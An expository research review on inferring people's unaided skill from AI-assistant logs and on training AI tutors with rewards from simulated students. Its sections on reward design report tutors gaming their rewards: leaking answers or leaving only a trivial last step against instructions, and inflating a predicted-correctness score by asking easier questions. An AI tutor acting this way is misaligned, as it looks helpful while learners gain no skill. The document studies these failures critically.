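A chat assistant's log holds the person's messages, the assistant's replies and the time of each. If the assistant sits inside another program, the log may also record what the person typed, pasted or deleted there. It doesn't record what they thought, what a colleague told them or what they asked another chatbot. This unrecorded use of other chatbots can be common. When Shen and Tamkin piloted an experiment on programmers for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers learned this because the coding platform recorded people copying the instructions and pasting in code, and because some participants admitted it.

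To turn messages into numbers, researchers label each message by what it does in the conversation. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts its labels from research on human tutoring. In its board game studies, "What should I do now?" counts as a request for the solution, and a message that gives a reason for avoiding a move counts as thinking aloud. One message can carry several labels. A person's score on a label is the share of their messages that carry it.

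Language models usually do the labelling, so someone has to check them against a human. The standard statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two coders agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. On 150 fresh messages, the three-model panel that Li and colleagues used reached 0.94 with a human coder for solution requests but only 0.62 for thinking aloud. Since about a third of messages were thinking aloud, 0.62 means that the panel and the human disagreed on roughly one message in six.

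The kind of help a person wants is also hard to label. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) sorted school students' requests by whether they sought an explanation of an idea, a procedure, confirmation, or the answer. Agreement between two trained people was only 0.53 before the researchers tightened the labeling rules. Under the final rules, agreement between a language model and an expert was 0.65 on the four categories, and 0.84 after the researchers merged them into two, one for understanding and one for answers or confirmation. The broader categories are more reliable, but they group students who check their own work with students who want the work done for them.

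Short conversations add more error. The Othello players in the study by Li and colleagues sent five or six messages each. If 31% of a person's messages are thinking aloud in the long run, the share in five or six of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. For a caseworker who sends 600 messages a month, the standard error is about 2 points. Workplace logs would therefore measure people's habits much more precisely than these experiments did, but those habits may still be a poor measure of skill.

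### How well the labels predict unaided scores

Li and colleagues recruited people who could write a good prompt but were not skilled players. Each played the end of a game with GPT-5.5 available as a coach and then played similar positions alone. The researchers gave the coach the best next move, so the quality of its advice hardly varied. In Connect Four, they scored 139 people on how many best moves they made, out of three, in one unaided position. In Othello, they scored 111 people on their final disc count, out of 64, averaged over two unaided boards.

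In Othello, people who thought aloud more did better alone, with a correlation of +0.36 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.50). People who asked for the solution more did worse alone, with a correlation of −0.22 (−0.40 to −0.03). The square of each correlation is the share of variance in people's ranks that it explains. Assuming roughly normal scores, the last column below converts each correlation into the chance of picking the better of two random players, where guessing gives 50%.

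| Measured while the assistant was on | Correlation with unaided score | Variance explained | Picks the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud, Othello | +0.36 | 13% | 62% |
| Thinking aloud, Connect Four | +0.18 | 3% | 56% |
| Words per message, Othello | +0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Asking for the solution, Othello | −0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Assisted score, Othello | −0.31 | 9% | 60% |

We can learn little about one person from these numbers. In the earlier example, caseworkers' unaided accuracies have a standard deviation of six percentage points. If thinking aloud predicted their accuracy as well as it predicted Othello scores, knowing a caseworker's thinking-aloud share would reduce our uncertainty about their accuracy from 6 points to 5.6. Six or seven unaided probes would reduce it as much.

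This comparison somewhat understates how informative the log is, because two Othello boards are a noisy test of skill, and that noise lowers every correlation with the scores. If half the variance in those scores was noise, the thinking-aloud share would be as informative as about fifteen probes, and a share based on hundreds of messages might be more informative. But the random error in probes shrinks as they accumulate, while a log proxy also has errors that more data won't remove, because people who talk in the same way can differ in skill.

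The negative correlation for the assisted score, which comes from the 97 people who finished every round, is the most striking number in the table. Asking for the solution correlated at +0.38 with the assisted score, which makes sense because the coach had the best move and would give it when asked. One participant opened with "where?!", typed "now?" four times and narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs after a 68-second conversation, but averaged 24 alone. Another never asked for a move and lost the assisted game with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best unaided score in the study. This participant described the coach as unhelpful, so a developer training on satisfaction would have counted the conversation as a failure.

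A single label can also cover quite different behavior. "I'm considering G2. Does this work?" counts as thinking aloud, but it also asks the assistant to judge the move. Messages that named a move and asked for a judgment had nearly seven times the odds of getting a direct answer, compared with other thinking aloud. Li and colleagues could not show that these messages predicted unaided scores any differently from other thinking aloud, because most people had sent only a few of them.

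### Changes during a session

Whole-session totals predicted competence less well in the study by Abdelghani and colleagues. Students aged 14 and 15 at three German academic-track schools took a short mathematics test, spent about half an hour preparing for another with a chatbot, and then took the second test alone. Scores on the first test explained about 16% of the variation in scores on the second. Adding four features of the whole session (the mix of requests, the amount of explicit planning and checking, total time, and time spent reading replies) raised this to 18%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the number of requests likewise explained nothing, and the share of time spent working alone explained only a little.

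The direction in which a student's requests changed was more informative. The researchers split each session in half and computed

$$\Delta = (u_{\text{late}} - a_{\text{late}}) - (u_{\text{early}} - a_{\text{early}})$$

where $u$ is the share of requests aimed at understanding and $a$ the share aimed at getting or confirming an answer. Most students drifted toward answers, with an average $\Delta$ of −0.20. Together with a similar index for planning and checking, $\Delta$ raised the explained variation from 16% to 26%, and nearly all of the increase came from $\Delta$. A student one standard deviation higher on $\Delta$ scored nearly 8 points higher on the second test, where the average was 53%.

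Change within one session is a useful proxy because it removes some of the stable differences between people. A student who always asks for explanations, whether from ability or politeness, has a $\Delta$ near zero. But $\Delta$ is very noisy here. The students made about six requests each, so about three in each half, and switching one of three from "answer" to "understanding" moves $\Delta$ by 0.67, slightly more than the standard deviation of $\Delta$ across all 89 students in the analysis.

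The direction of causation is also unclear. A student who has understood the material by the halfway point can go on to ask why a method works, while one who is still lost near the end may just want the answer. Students had to send at least six relevant messages, so some late messages may have been filler. In these cases a falling $\Delta$ would be a symptom of not having learned, which could still help with prediction but would give the assistant nothing to act on.

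The weak result for whole-session features is compatible with the Othello result. The German study coded the kind of help students wanted and didn't measure thinking aloud in the same way. With 89 students, it also had only about an even chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.22, the size Li and colleagues found for solution requests.

### Six patterns among programmers

Shen and Tamkin coded behavior in more detail by watching screen recordings. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, with or without a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The assistant group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is 15%, though the paper reports 17%. The effect is 0.74 standard deviations (interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3). The assistant group was not significantly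 faster on the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the median programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

The random assignment supports the claim that access to this assistant lowered quiz scores. The researchers then sorted the people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

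| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
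| Had the AI repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the three high-scoring patterns averaged 69%, and the twelve in the low-scoring patterns averaged 33%. That 37-point gap is suspiciously large. The study's effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of a little over 20 points. With that spread, splitting people in half by quiz score would produce a gap of about 33 to 37 points. So grouping people by pattern separates high scorers from low scorers about as well as grouping them by score would.

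The patterns probably fit these 24 people more closely than they would fit others. If they fit everyone this well, a recording of someone at work would reveal nearly everything about how they will do on the quiz, which is far out of line with the Othello and mathematics results. Shen and Tamkin drew up the patterns after the experiment, from the number and type of questions people asked and the time they spent coding. Even if the patterns had nothing to do with learning, dividing 24 people into six groups and ranking them by average score would give a gap of around 15 points. The 86% comes from two people, and its standard error is about 15 points.

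The patterns are still good hypotheses. The programmers who had the AI write everything and those who asked questions afterward produced almost the same log until the code was finished. If the difference in their scores is real, a proxy that counts requests for code would miss it. Retyping and time at the keyboard, two other plausible proxies, did badly. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so the extra time doesn't seem to have taught them much.

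Time spent actively coding is harder to use because its relationship to skill changes direction depending on who is compared. People without AI spent more time coding and scored higher than people with it. But within each group, those who spent more time coding scored lower, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to experienced programmers needing less time. A developer who fitted a proxy to logs from users of a single assistant would therefore conclude that active work goes with low skill. If the developer then used that proxy to compare assistants, the assistant that leaves people with less to do would get the better score.

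### Using a skill and forming one

Companies that run assistants have far more data than any of these experiments, but the data don't include scores for unaided work. Fan argues that such data mostly record people using skills they already have, and can't show whether anyone is forming new ones. For example, a caseworker with twenty years' experience and a trainee can leave identical logs when they ask for a summary of the travel-cost rule, even though the request saves the caseworker five minutes and may replace the only practice the trainee would have had that week.

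It is also hard to tell which kind of user dominates a large dataset. Fan combined Anthropic's published usage figures with education requirements for 670 US occupations. Average exposure to AI was 12–13% in occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. This suggests the data lean toward skilled work, but an occupation's entry requirements don't show whether a particular user is an expert or is learning something new. Fan also cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations that classed about 47% as direct, meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the output with little further exchange. These users are known to be learners, but nobody tested them afterward, so we can't tell from the 47% whether the students in direct conversations learned less.

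Fan tried to fill this gap with an existing dataset of 181 university students that includes both their conversations and their grades. They did much better on assignments, for which AI was available, than on supervised exams. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, and there were too few students to compare different styles of use. Hence Fan proposes a study designed for the purpose:

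1. Students consent to share their logs from ordinary coursework and take a test without AI at the start.

2. A classifier, checked against human coders, labels each exchange by topic and by which parts of the thinking the student did.

3. The students later take unaided tests on the same topics, both immediately and after a delay, with some new problems to test transfer.

4. In a separate experiment, researchers randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers, gives hints, comments on their attempts, or evaluates their attempts.

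Fan adds a check that the coded behavior varies among people who have the same version of the assistant. An assistant that only gives hints will produce logs full of hints, and a classifier that detects those hints identifies only which version a person used, which the developer already knows.

The same design would suit the caseworkers. A year of logs and a few dozen unaided files from each of a thousand caseworkers would show which features predict $C$ in actual casework, and the classifier could then screen many more people for possible loss of skill. But the logs from the first part of such a study can show only which features correlate with skill, not whether an assistant that changes what people type would also change what they can do.

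### Does changing the behavior change the score?

Suppose half of the caseworkers are curious about the rules. They explain their thinking in 60% of their messages and score 85% when working alone, while the others explain theirs in 20% and score 75%. The share of messages with an explanation then predicts solo scores very well. If the developer releases a version that asks everyone to explain their thinking, and the others' share also rises to 60%, a measure fitted to the old logs would estimate average competence at 85%. If typing explanations has no effect on skill, the true average is still 80%, so the measure is five points too high for the new version but not for the old one. An assistant trained on such a measure could find many ways to steer users into the behavior that scores well.

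Li and colleagues tried to account for this possibility by adjusting for three measures of skill from before the coach appeared: whether a player's first move was correct, how confident the player was in it, and how the player rated their own ability. The adjustment barely changed the link between thinking aloud and unaided scores. But among 100 people who played without AI, none of the three measures predicted results on the later boards, so adjusting for them could hardly have removed any difference in skill. The people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages also held 1.8 more discs per unaided game than the group without AI. This compares only the players who thought aloud most with the whole group without AI, which includes people who would have thought aloud just as much with a coach.

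Li and colleagues showed that the way people ask affects the help they get. They rewrote real messages and sent both versions to the assistant with everything else unchanged. Turning a question about a particular move into a request for the best move raised the share of direct answers from 46% to 94%. Testing whether the way people ask also affects what they can do afterward would require an experiment that changes how they ask and then tests them without the assistant.

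Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran an experiment with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practiced ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only if they explicitly asked for it. Some also saw a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. The message also suggested something to notice about their understanding, but didn't tell them how much help to request. Others earned points for correct answers: 10 with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points were worth no money. A fourth AI group had both the messages and the points.

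| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages cut the odds of asking for a complete answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half (1.51). With the groups in the table combined, people who saw the messages asked for the answer on 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for those who didn't, and scored 65.5% on the test, compared with 60%. The gain in test scores is imprecise, with a rough interval of 0 to 11 points. There was no evidence that the points scheme changed either outcome. So one way of changing the logged behavior also came with better unaided scores, which the correlations could not show.

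The messages probably helped in some way besides reducing requests for answers, for instance by prompting people to check whether they had understood, which was one of their purposes. If asking for fewer answers had produced the whole gain, each one-point drop in asking would have added about 1.1 points to the test score. People without the messages would then have averaged about 78% instead of 60% if they had asked for no answers. But the group without AI, which couldn't ask for any, scored 65%. That comparison is rough because the group also had no guidance.

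An assistant rewarded in training for fewer answer requests could reduce them by making answers slow or awkward to obtain. This wouldn't prompt people to check their understanding, so most of the benefit might be lost. A cleaner test would randomly assign people either to explain their reasoning before each reply or to type something equally long but unrelated. Comparing how the two groups' scores change between a pretest and a final unaided test would show how much the explaining itself contributes.

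### What people report about their own skill

A developer could also ask people how well they would manage alone. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 professional writers for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Writers who saw generative AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills than those who saw it mainly as a collaborator. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers note that people may not know how far their own skills have decayed.

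The Othello study shows why self-reports are particularly risky for comparing assistants. After the unaided games, players' ratings of their own success correlated at 0.41 with the number of discs they held. That explains 17% of the variance, more than thinking aloud did, although players could presumably see from the board who had won. Yet people who had earlier used the coach rated their success higher than those who had never had it (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), while their scores were almost the same. A developer needs to compare groups, and the ratings were misleading for that purpose, although they were informative within each group.

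Self-reports are sometimes right about which group learned more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they did learn more. Stated plans are less reliable. The German students' stated goals for their session did no better than chance at matching the kinds of help they later requested.

### Rewarding a person's influence

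Some researchers compute a reward from behavior without estimating skill. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions influence what happens next. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, since someone with more influence can pursue whatever goal they have. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applies the idea to programming, with an assistant that writes the predictable stretches of code and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

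A common definition of empowerment in a situation $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the person's action, $S'$ the situation that follows some time later, and $I$ the mutual information between them, meaning how many bits the action reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person might choose. If she has four options and each reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is two bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

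Rewarding the assistant for the person's influence is an attractive way to address lost skill, because an assistant that takes over every decision leaves the person with no influence and gets no reward. It also requires only records of what people did and what happened afterward. But a person can have a lot of influence with the assistant present and still make poor decisions without it.

Suppose an assistant reads each benefits file, identifies the rules that apply, and offers the caseworker four choices: approve, deny, ask for documents or refer the case. It explains the likely consequences and carries out her choice without error. She decides every case, and her empowerment is two bits. After a year in which the assistant has always identified the rules for her, her accuracy when she works without it falls from 80% to 60%. Her empowerment is still two bits, because her choice still determines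 what happens to the household.

A second assistant leaves the noticing and the paperwork to her. She sometimes slips in carrying out her decisions, so 90% of them have the result she intended and the other 10% are spread evenly over the three other outcomes. Her empowerment is about 1.4 bits. Even if the practice keeps her accuracy without the assistant at 80%, the empowerment objective favors the first assistant, whose user is 20 points less accurate when working alone.

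Measuring a caseworker's influence from the choices she actually makes, instead of from all those open to her, can be even worse. Suppose that on a given file she picks the right one of four outcomes 80% of the time, spreads her mistakes evenly over the other three, and always gets the outcome she picks. Her choices then carry about 1.0 bits of information about the outcome. This rises to about 1.6 bits if her accuracy drops to 60%, because her decisions become less predictable, and falls to zero if she always decides correctly.

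Computing empowerment with the assistant switched off would detect some losses, such as no longer knowing how to carry out a referral. But it would still score a wrong decision as highly as a right one, and it would require records of people working alone.

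## Training assistants on the scores of simulated people

Every method so far needs scores from real people deciding some cases alone, and people can't supply those scores as fast as training uses them. A training run may go through tens of thousands of conversations, and it needs new ones whenever the assistant changes. There are also few records of any one person. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of essays by learners of English in which the median learner had written three.

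Some researchers therefore use a simulated student, a model that stands in for the person during training. The assistant talks with the simulated student, a program scores the student's answers, and the score becomes the reward. The program can also reset the simulated student to exactly the same state and compare eight different explanations of one problem, which isn't possible with a real person because the first explanation changes how she responds to the second.

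Researchers have tried rewards based on simulated people's scores mainly with AI tutors. A tutor is supposed to leave people able to work without it, so its reward comes closer to measuring their competence than the usual reward for a good answer does. School mathematics is convenient for this training because a program can check the answers.

### A reward for solving the problem after the dialogue

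The most explicit example is *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to tutor another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

1. The program picks a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer. The researchers kept only problems that the student model solves alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

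2. Tutor and student hold a dialogue of up to 16 turns. In half of the dialogues the student starts by showing an attempt, and in the other half the tutor starts.

3. The student then gives several final answers to the problem. The share of right answers is the post-dialogue solve rate, $r_{\text{sol}}$.

4. A third model judges the whole dialogue four times, twice for whether the tutor gave away the solution and twice for whether the help was appropriate. If all four verdicts are favorable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

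5. The program combines the two numbers into the reward
$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - w\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}})$$
where $w$ is the weight of the penalty for an unfavorable verdict.

6. The program runs eight dialogues on each problem and compares their rewards. It then adjusts the tutor so that the kinds of message in the better dialogues become more likely.

One pass through the 10,000 training problems takes 80,000 dialogues. A thousand caseworkers, each holding one dialogue a day, would need 80 working days to complete them, and a developer would have to keep updating the tutor during that time.

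The penalty is meant to prevent answer leakage, in which the tutor gives away the solution to the item on which the student will be scored. Suppose the tutor states the solution in one dialogue and the student then always answers correctly, while in another the tutor gives hints and the student answers correctly 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the first dialogue scores 1.0 and the second 0.6. If the judge catches the leak, the dialogue with hints scores higher at any penalty weight above 0.4. At a weight of 1 or more, no dialogue that the judge rejects can score higher than one it accepts.

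Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a model from a different company judging whether they had leaked the solution.

| Penalty weight | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
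| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdict only, no solve rate | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor mostly learned to give the answer away. Some low-penalty tutors left only a trivial last step such as "2+3=?", although they were instructed not to. With a penalty weight of 1.5, the tutor did better than the untrained model on both measures. The judge found leaks in 5.4% of its dialogues, which can add at most 5.4 points to the average, so at least 15.8 of its 21.2 points came from dialogues in which the judge found no leak.

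The tradeoff between the two goals is uneven. The tutor with a weight of 1.0 did worse on both than the tutors at 0.75 and 1.25. Its leak rate is almost eight percentage points higher than that of the tutor at 0.75. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 test problems, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. Raising the weight slightly to reduce leaks could therefore increase them.

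These leak rates also apply only to cooperative students. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that a tutor trained this way leaked far more often when simulated students pushed hard for the answer.

### A student whose knowledge never changes

After the dialogue, the simulated student answers the problem it just discussed, with the whole conversation still in its input. Its weights, the stored numbers that encode what a language model has learned, do not change. Once the program deletes the conversation, the student would therefore solve the problem only as often as it did at the start. This is like the caseworker discussing a file with the assistant and then deciding that file with the transcript open on her desk.

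The score therefore contains no information about retention. No tutor can change this student's own competence ($C$ in the notation of the first section). The tutor without a penalty raises $M$ by 36 points but does not raise $C$, and neither does the tutor with the largest penalty.

The method could still work as an indirect guide. A conversation that leads a weak model to the right answer without stating that answer may contain help that also teaches people. That is plausible, but the solve rate can't test it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that measuring real learning would require a delayed test of transfer, and that nobody had tried their tutors on real students.

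An easy improvement would be to score the student on a different problem that needs the same method. A tutor would then gain little by only saying "the answer is 42", but might still gain by explaining the method. If the student can still see the conversation, though, the score would measure how well it applies an explanation it is reading, whereas people at work have to apply the method without the explanation in front of them.

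### Rewarding a correct next reply

When a tutor is scored only at the end of a dialogue, it is hard to tell which of its messages helped. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) instead scored each message by the chance that the student's next reply would be correct, as predicted by a language model trained for knowledge tracing.

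For each point in a dialogue they collected four possible tutor messages, one from a human tutor and three from language models. Each message received the score

$$s = 0.5\,y + 0.5\,r$$

where $y$ is the predicted chance of a correct reply and $r$ is GPT-4o's mark for the quality of the teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When two messages differed by more than 0.1, the pair went into the training data, and the tutor learned to prefer the better one.

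On new dialogues, the predicted chance averaged 65% for the trained tutor's messages, 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own.

Most of the gain came from asking easier questions. In one dialogue, a student had to work out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total profit, which the student had a predicted 59% chance of answering correctly. The trained tutor asked for $50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance to 84%. Both messages got 10 out of 10 for teaching. If both had been candidates in training, the easier question would have scored 0.125 higher, a large enough difference to count.

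Breaking a problem into smaller steps is often good teaching, but it raises the reward whether or not the student could have found those steps alone. An assistant that asked the caseworker "Is this client over 60?" would get a correct reply nearly every time, and she would never have to notice that the client's age affects the travel-cost rule.

The 65% also comes from the same predictor that supplied the training reward. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, that predictor assigns the higher probability to the correct one about 76% of the time. The 76% was measured on dialogues in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so it doesn't show how well the predictor works for children.

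As an independent check, Scarlatos and colleagues asked two university students to rank messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. The trained tutor's messages ranked highest on average, but the two raters' rankings hardly agreed with each other (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) or with the predictor (0.08 on average). Apparently, people can't reliably judge from a transcript which message will help. The researchers call the absence of real students their most important limitation.

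### Students modelled on real people

Yang and colleagues tried to make the simulated student more realistic by training it on records of real learners. They first trained one model on many people's records in a subject, to pick up common mistakes, and then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. The subjects were chess, English writing and mathematics.

They scored each copy on behavioral fidelity and guidance responsiveness. Behavioral fidelity measures how closely the copy's answers match the real person's. In chess, this is the share of positions in which the copy picks the move the player made. Guidance responsiveness measures how often the copy corrects a wrong answer after reading a tutor's advice. They mainly compared the copies with GPT-5.4, prompted to play the same student.

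| | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The gain in fidelity is large in chess and small elsewhere. The chess gain is large partly because GPT-5.4 did so badly there. By comparison, Maia2, an existing program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, reached 0.45. But Maia2 can't take advice as input, so it couldn't be used to train a tutor that gives explanations.

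Responsiveness is harder to interpret because it compares the simulated student's answer with the corrected answer, such as the best move according to a chess engine, rather than with what the real student did next. In chess and mathematics, the real learners never saw the advice, because a language model wrote it afterwards. If real players found the best move after such advice 60% of the time, a perfectly realistic simulator would score 0.60 and rank below one that scored 0.91. Yang and colleagues reply, correctly, that a tutor can't learn anything from a student who ignores advice, but a student who takes nearly all advice makes every tutor look effective.

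They then used the chess simulator to train a tutor. In each round, the tutor was shown a wrong move from a real game and gave advice, and the simulator chose a new move. The reward depended on how much higher the engine rated the new move than the original. This step used the model of players in general, not the individual copies. They trained a second tutor the same way, with GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive chess players then rated both tutors and the model both had started from, which had been trained on examples but not with reinforcement learning.

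| Tutor | Advice without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained on a GPT-5.4 student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained on StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained on a GPT-5.4 student scored four points lower on accuracy than its starting version. With 74 ratings, that difference amounts to three ratings and could easily be chance. The result doesn't show that training with a prompted student makes a tutor worse, nor does it suggest that the training made this tutor more accurate.

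The StudentSim tutor's lead of 11 ratings over the starting version in accuracy is harder to dismiss. However, its reward had two extra parts, a penalty for advice that misdescribed the board and a score for following the intended teaching style. These targeted much the same things the raters judged, which were accuracy and personalization. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts work only because they use the trained simulator's internal representations. Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much a more realistic student would help without them. A fairer test would give the GPT-5.4 tutor a separate check for board errors, or train the StudentSim tutor on move quality alone.

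The raters assessed the advice, but nobody tested whether players who received it later chose better moves. Yang and colleagues leave the question of how people acquire, retain and forget knowledge to future work.

### How closely simulated students match real ones

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online conversations between trained tutors and middle-school students. Given each conversation up to some point, a model generated the student's next reply, which the researchers compared with the student's actual reply.

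One of the simulated students was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used. When the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake about 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real conversations matched the pupil's mistake 5–8% of the time. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the pupil had behaved in the same conversation, it matched the mistake only 19% of the time.

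Even a perfect simulation would score below 100% on this test, because the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day. The researchers don't know how high it would score. But the prompted student's errors were also systematic. It answered correctly and asked for information more often than the pupils did. A tutor trained on such a student gets too little practice with real misunderstandings, and its explanations will seem to work better than they do.

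Zhao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they prompted a model to play a student who tries to extract the answer from the tutor. The model often worked out the answer itself. Capable models seem to have trouble simulating someone who doesn't know the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing a weak model and problems that it often gets wrong, so their student didn't have to pretend. But it has the difficulties of a small language model, which can differ from a person's. The model may fail a problem because of a slip in a long calculation that would be easy for a person with a calculator, while a pupil may be stuck on an idea that the model handles easily.

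More training on real conversations makes simulated pupils resemble real ones more closely, but differences remain. The models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on pupils' replies matched the type of reply, such as an answer or a question, about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for the prompted student. They still wrote much the same way for every pupil, whereas some real pupils are terse, some talk a lot and some seem helpless throughout. Partly for this reason, the researchers want developers to test tutors on real students before releasing them widely.

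### Checks against human learning

For training, the reward has to rank two tutors by how much real people would learn from them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this interventional fidelity, meaning that the simulated learner changes as a real one would after different actions by the tutor. Realistic replies, such as ones that reproduce pupils' spelling mistakes, are neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

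Checking it requires measurements of human learning, which are rare. Adak and colleagues reviewed research published through August 2026 and classified 88 studies of language-model tutors by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component works or a response is adequate | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
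| A task or conversation turns out better | 17 |
| People learned | 9 |
| People transferred or retained what they learned | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 34 reported some outcome for the learner or the task. Ten of those measured human learning, and one of the ten measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 only proposed a component or a test and never claimed that anybody had learned, so these counts aren't a failure rate. Fifteen studies trained a tutor specifically to teach, and 14 used simulated students. Adak and colleagues place both the tutor rewarded for the solve rate and the one rewarded for the next reply on the third level, where the interaction improves but nobody has shown that people learned.

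The ten studies that measured learning are fairly encouraging about tutors in general. Several controlled experiments found that people learned more when the help had a good teaching structure or adapted to their needs. However, one tutor engaged students more than reading did, but they learned no more from it in the short term. The review also cites an experiment with a delayed test in which immediate success didn't correspond to durable learning. A reward computed at the end of a dialogue can only reflect immediate success.

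The closest thing to a test of competence-oriented training on real people is a five-month high school trial by Chung and others, which Adak and colleagues describe. A reinforcement learning system chose each student's next exercise using signals from their work with a language-model tutor. Those students did better on an unaided final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. However, the trial tested the order of practice, not whether rewarding a tutor's messages with simulated scores would have the same effect.

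### Simulating someone who already has the skill

These tutors work with learners who have just made a mistake or usually would make one. An experienced caseworker, by contrast, gets 80% of files right without help and wants to finish the file in front of her. The worry is that her decision skill will be worse next year.

A simulated student whose weights never change can't show a loss of skill. In the first section's example, users of the assistant that gives finished answers fall from 80% to 70% when they work alone. A simulated caseworker with fixed weights would still score 80%, so under the weighting used in that example, training would choose that assistant over the one that asks for the caseworker's view first.

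In this example, any predicted loss above four points is enough to choose the right assistant, so the simulator doesn't have to predict the ten-point loss exactly. But a language model's weights don't fade with disuse, so the developer must either program the forgetting or learn it from data. Either way, the simulator needs a separate skill level for each rule, which rises when the caseworker applies that rule herself.

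How often the assistant should give answers then depends on how fast people forget. By the half-life formula in the section on counterfactual estimates, a caseworker who last applied a rule 120 days ago keeps 25% of the memory's strength if the half-life is 60 days, and 87% if it is 600. With the shorter half-life, the assistant should let her handle such files regularly, while with the longer one it could give her the answer most of the time. Developers can't determine from short dialogues with students which half-life is closer to the truth.

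The simulation would also have to cover months of work, because a caseworker's skill depends on everything she did over that period. She decides how much to rely on the assistant, and the Los Angeles caseworkers often rejected correct suggestions on hard questions. A simulated caseworker who took good advice nine times in ten would therefore be far too compliant. A realistic simulation should sometimes have her ignore advice, stop reading explanations, or open another chatbot when the assistant keeps asking questions.

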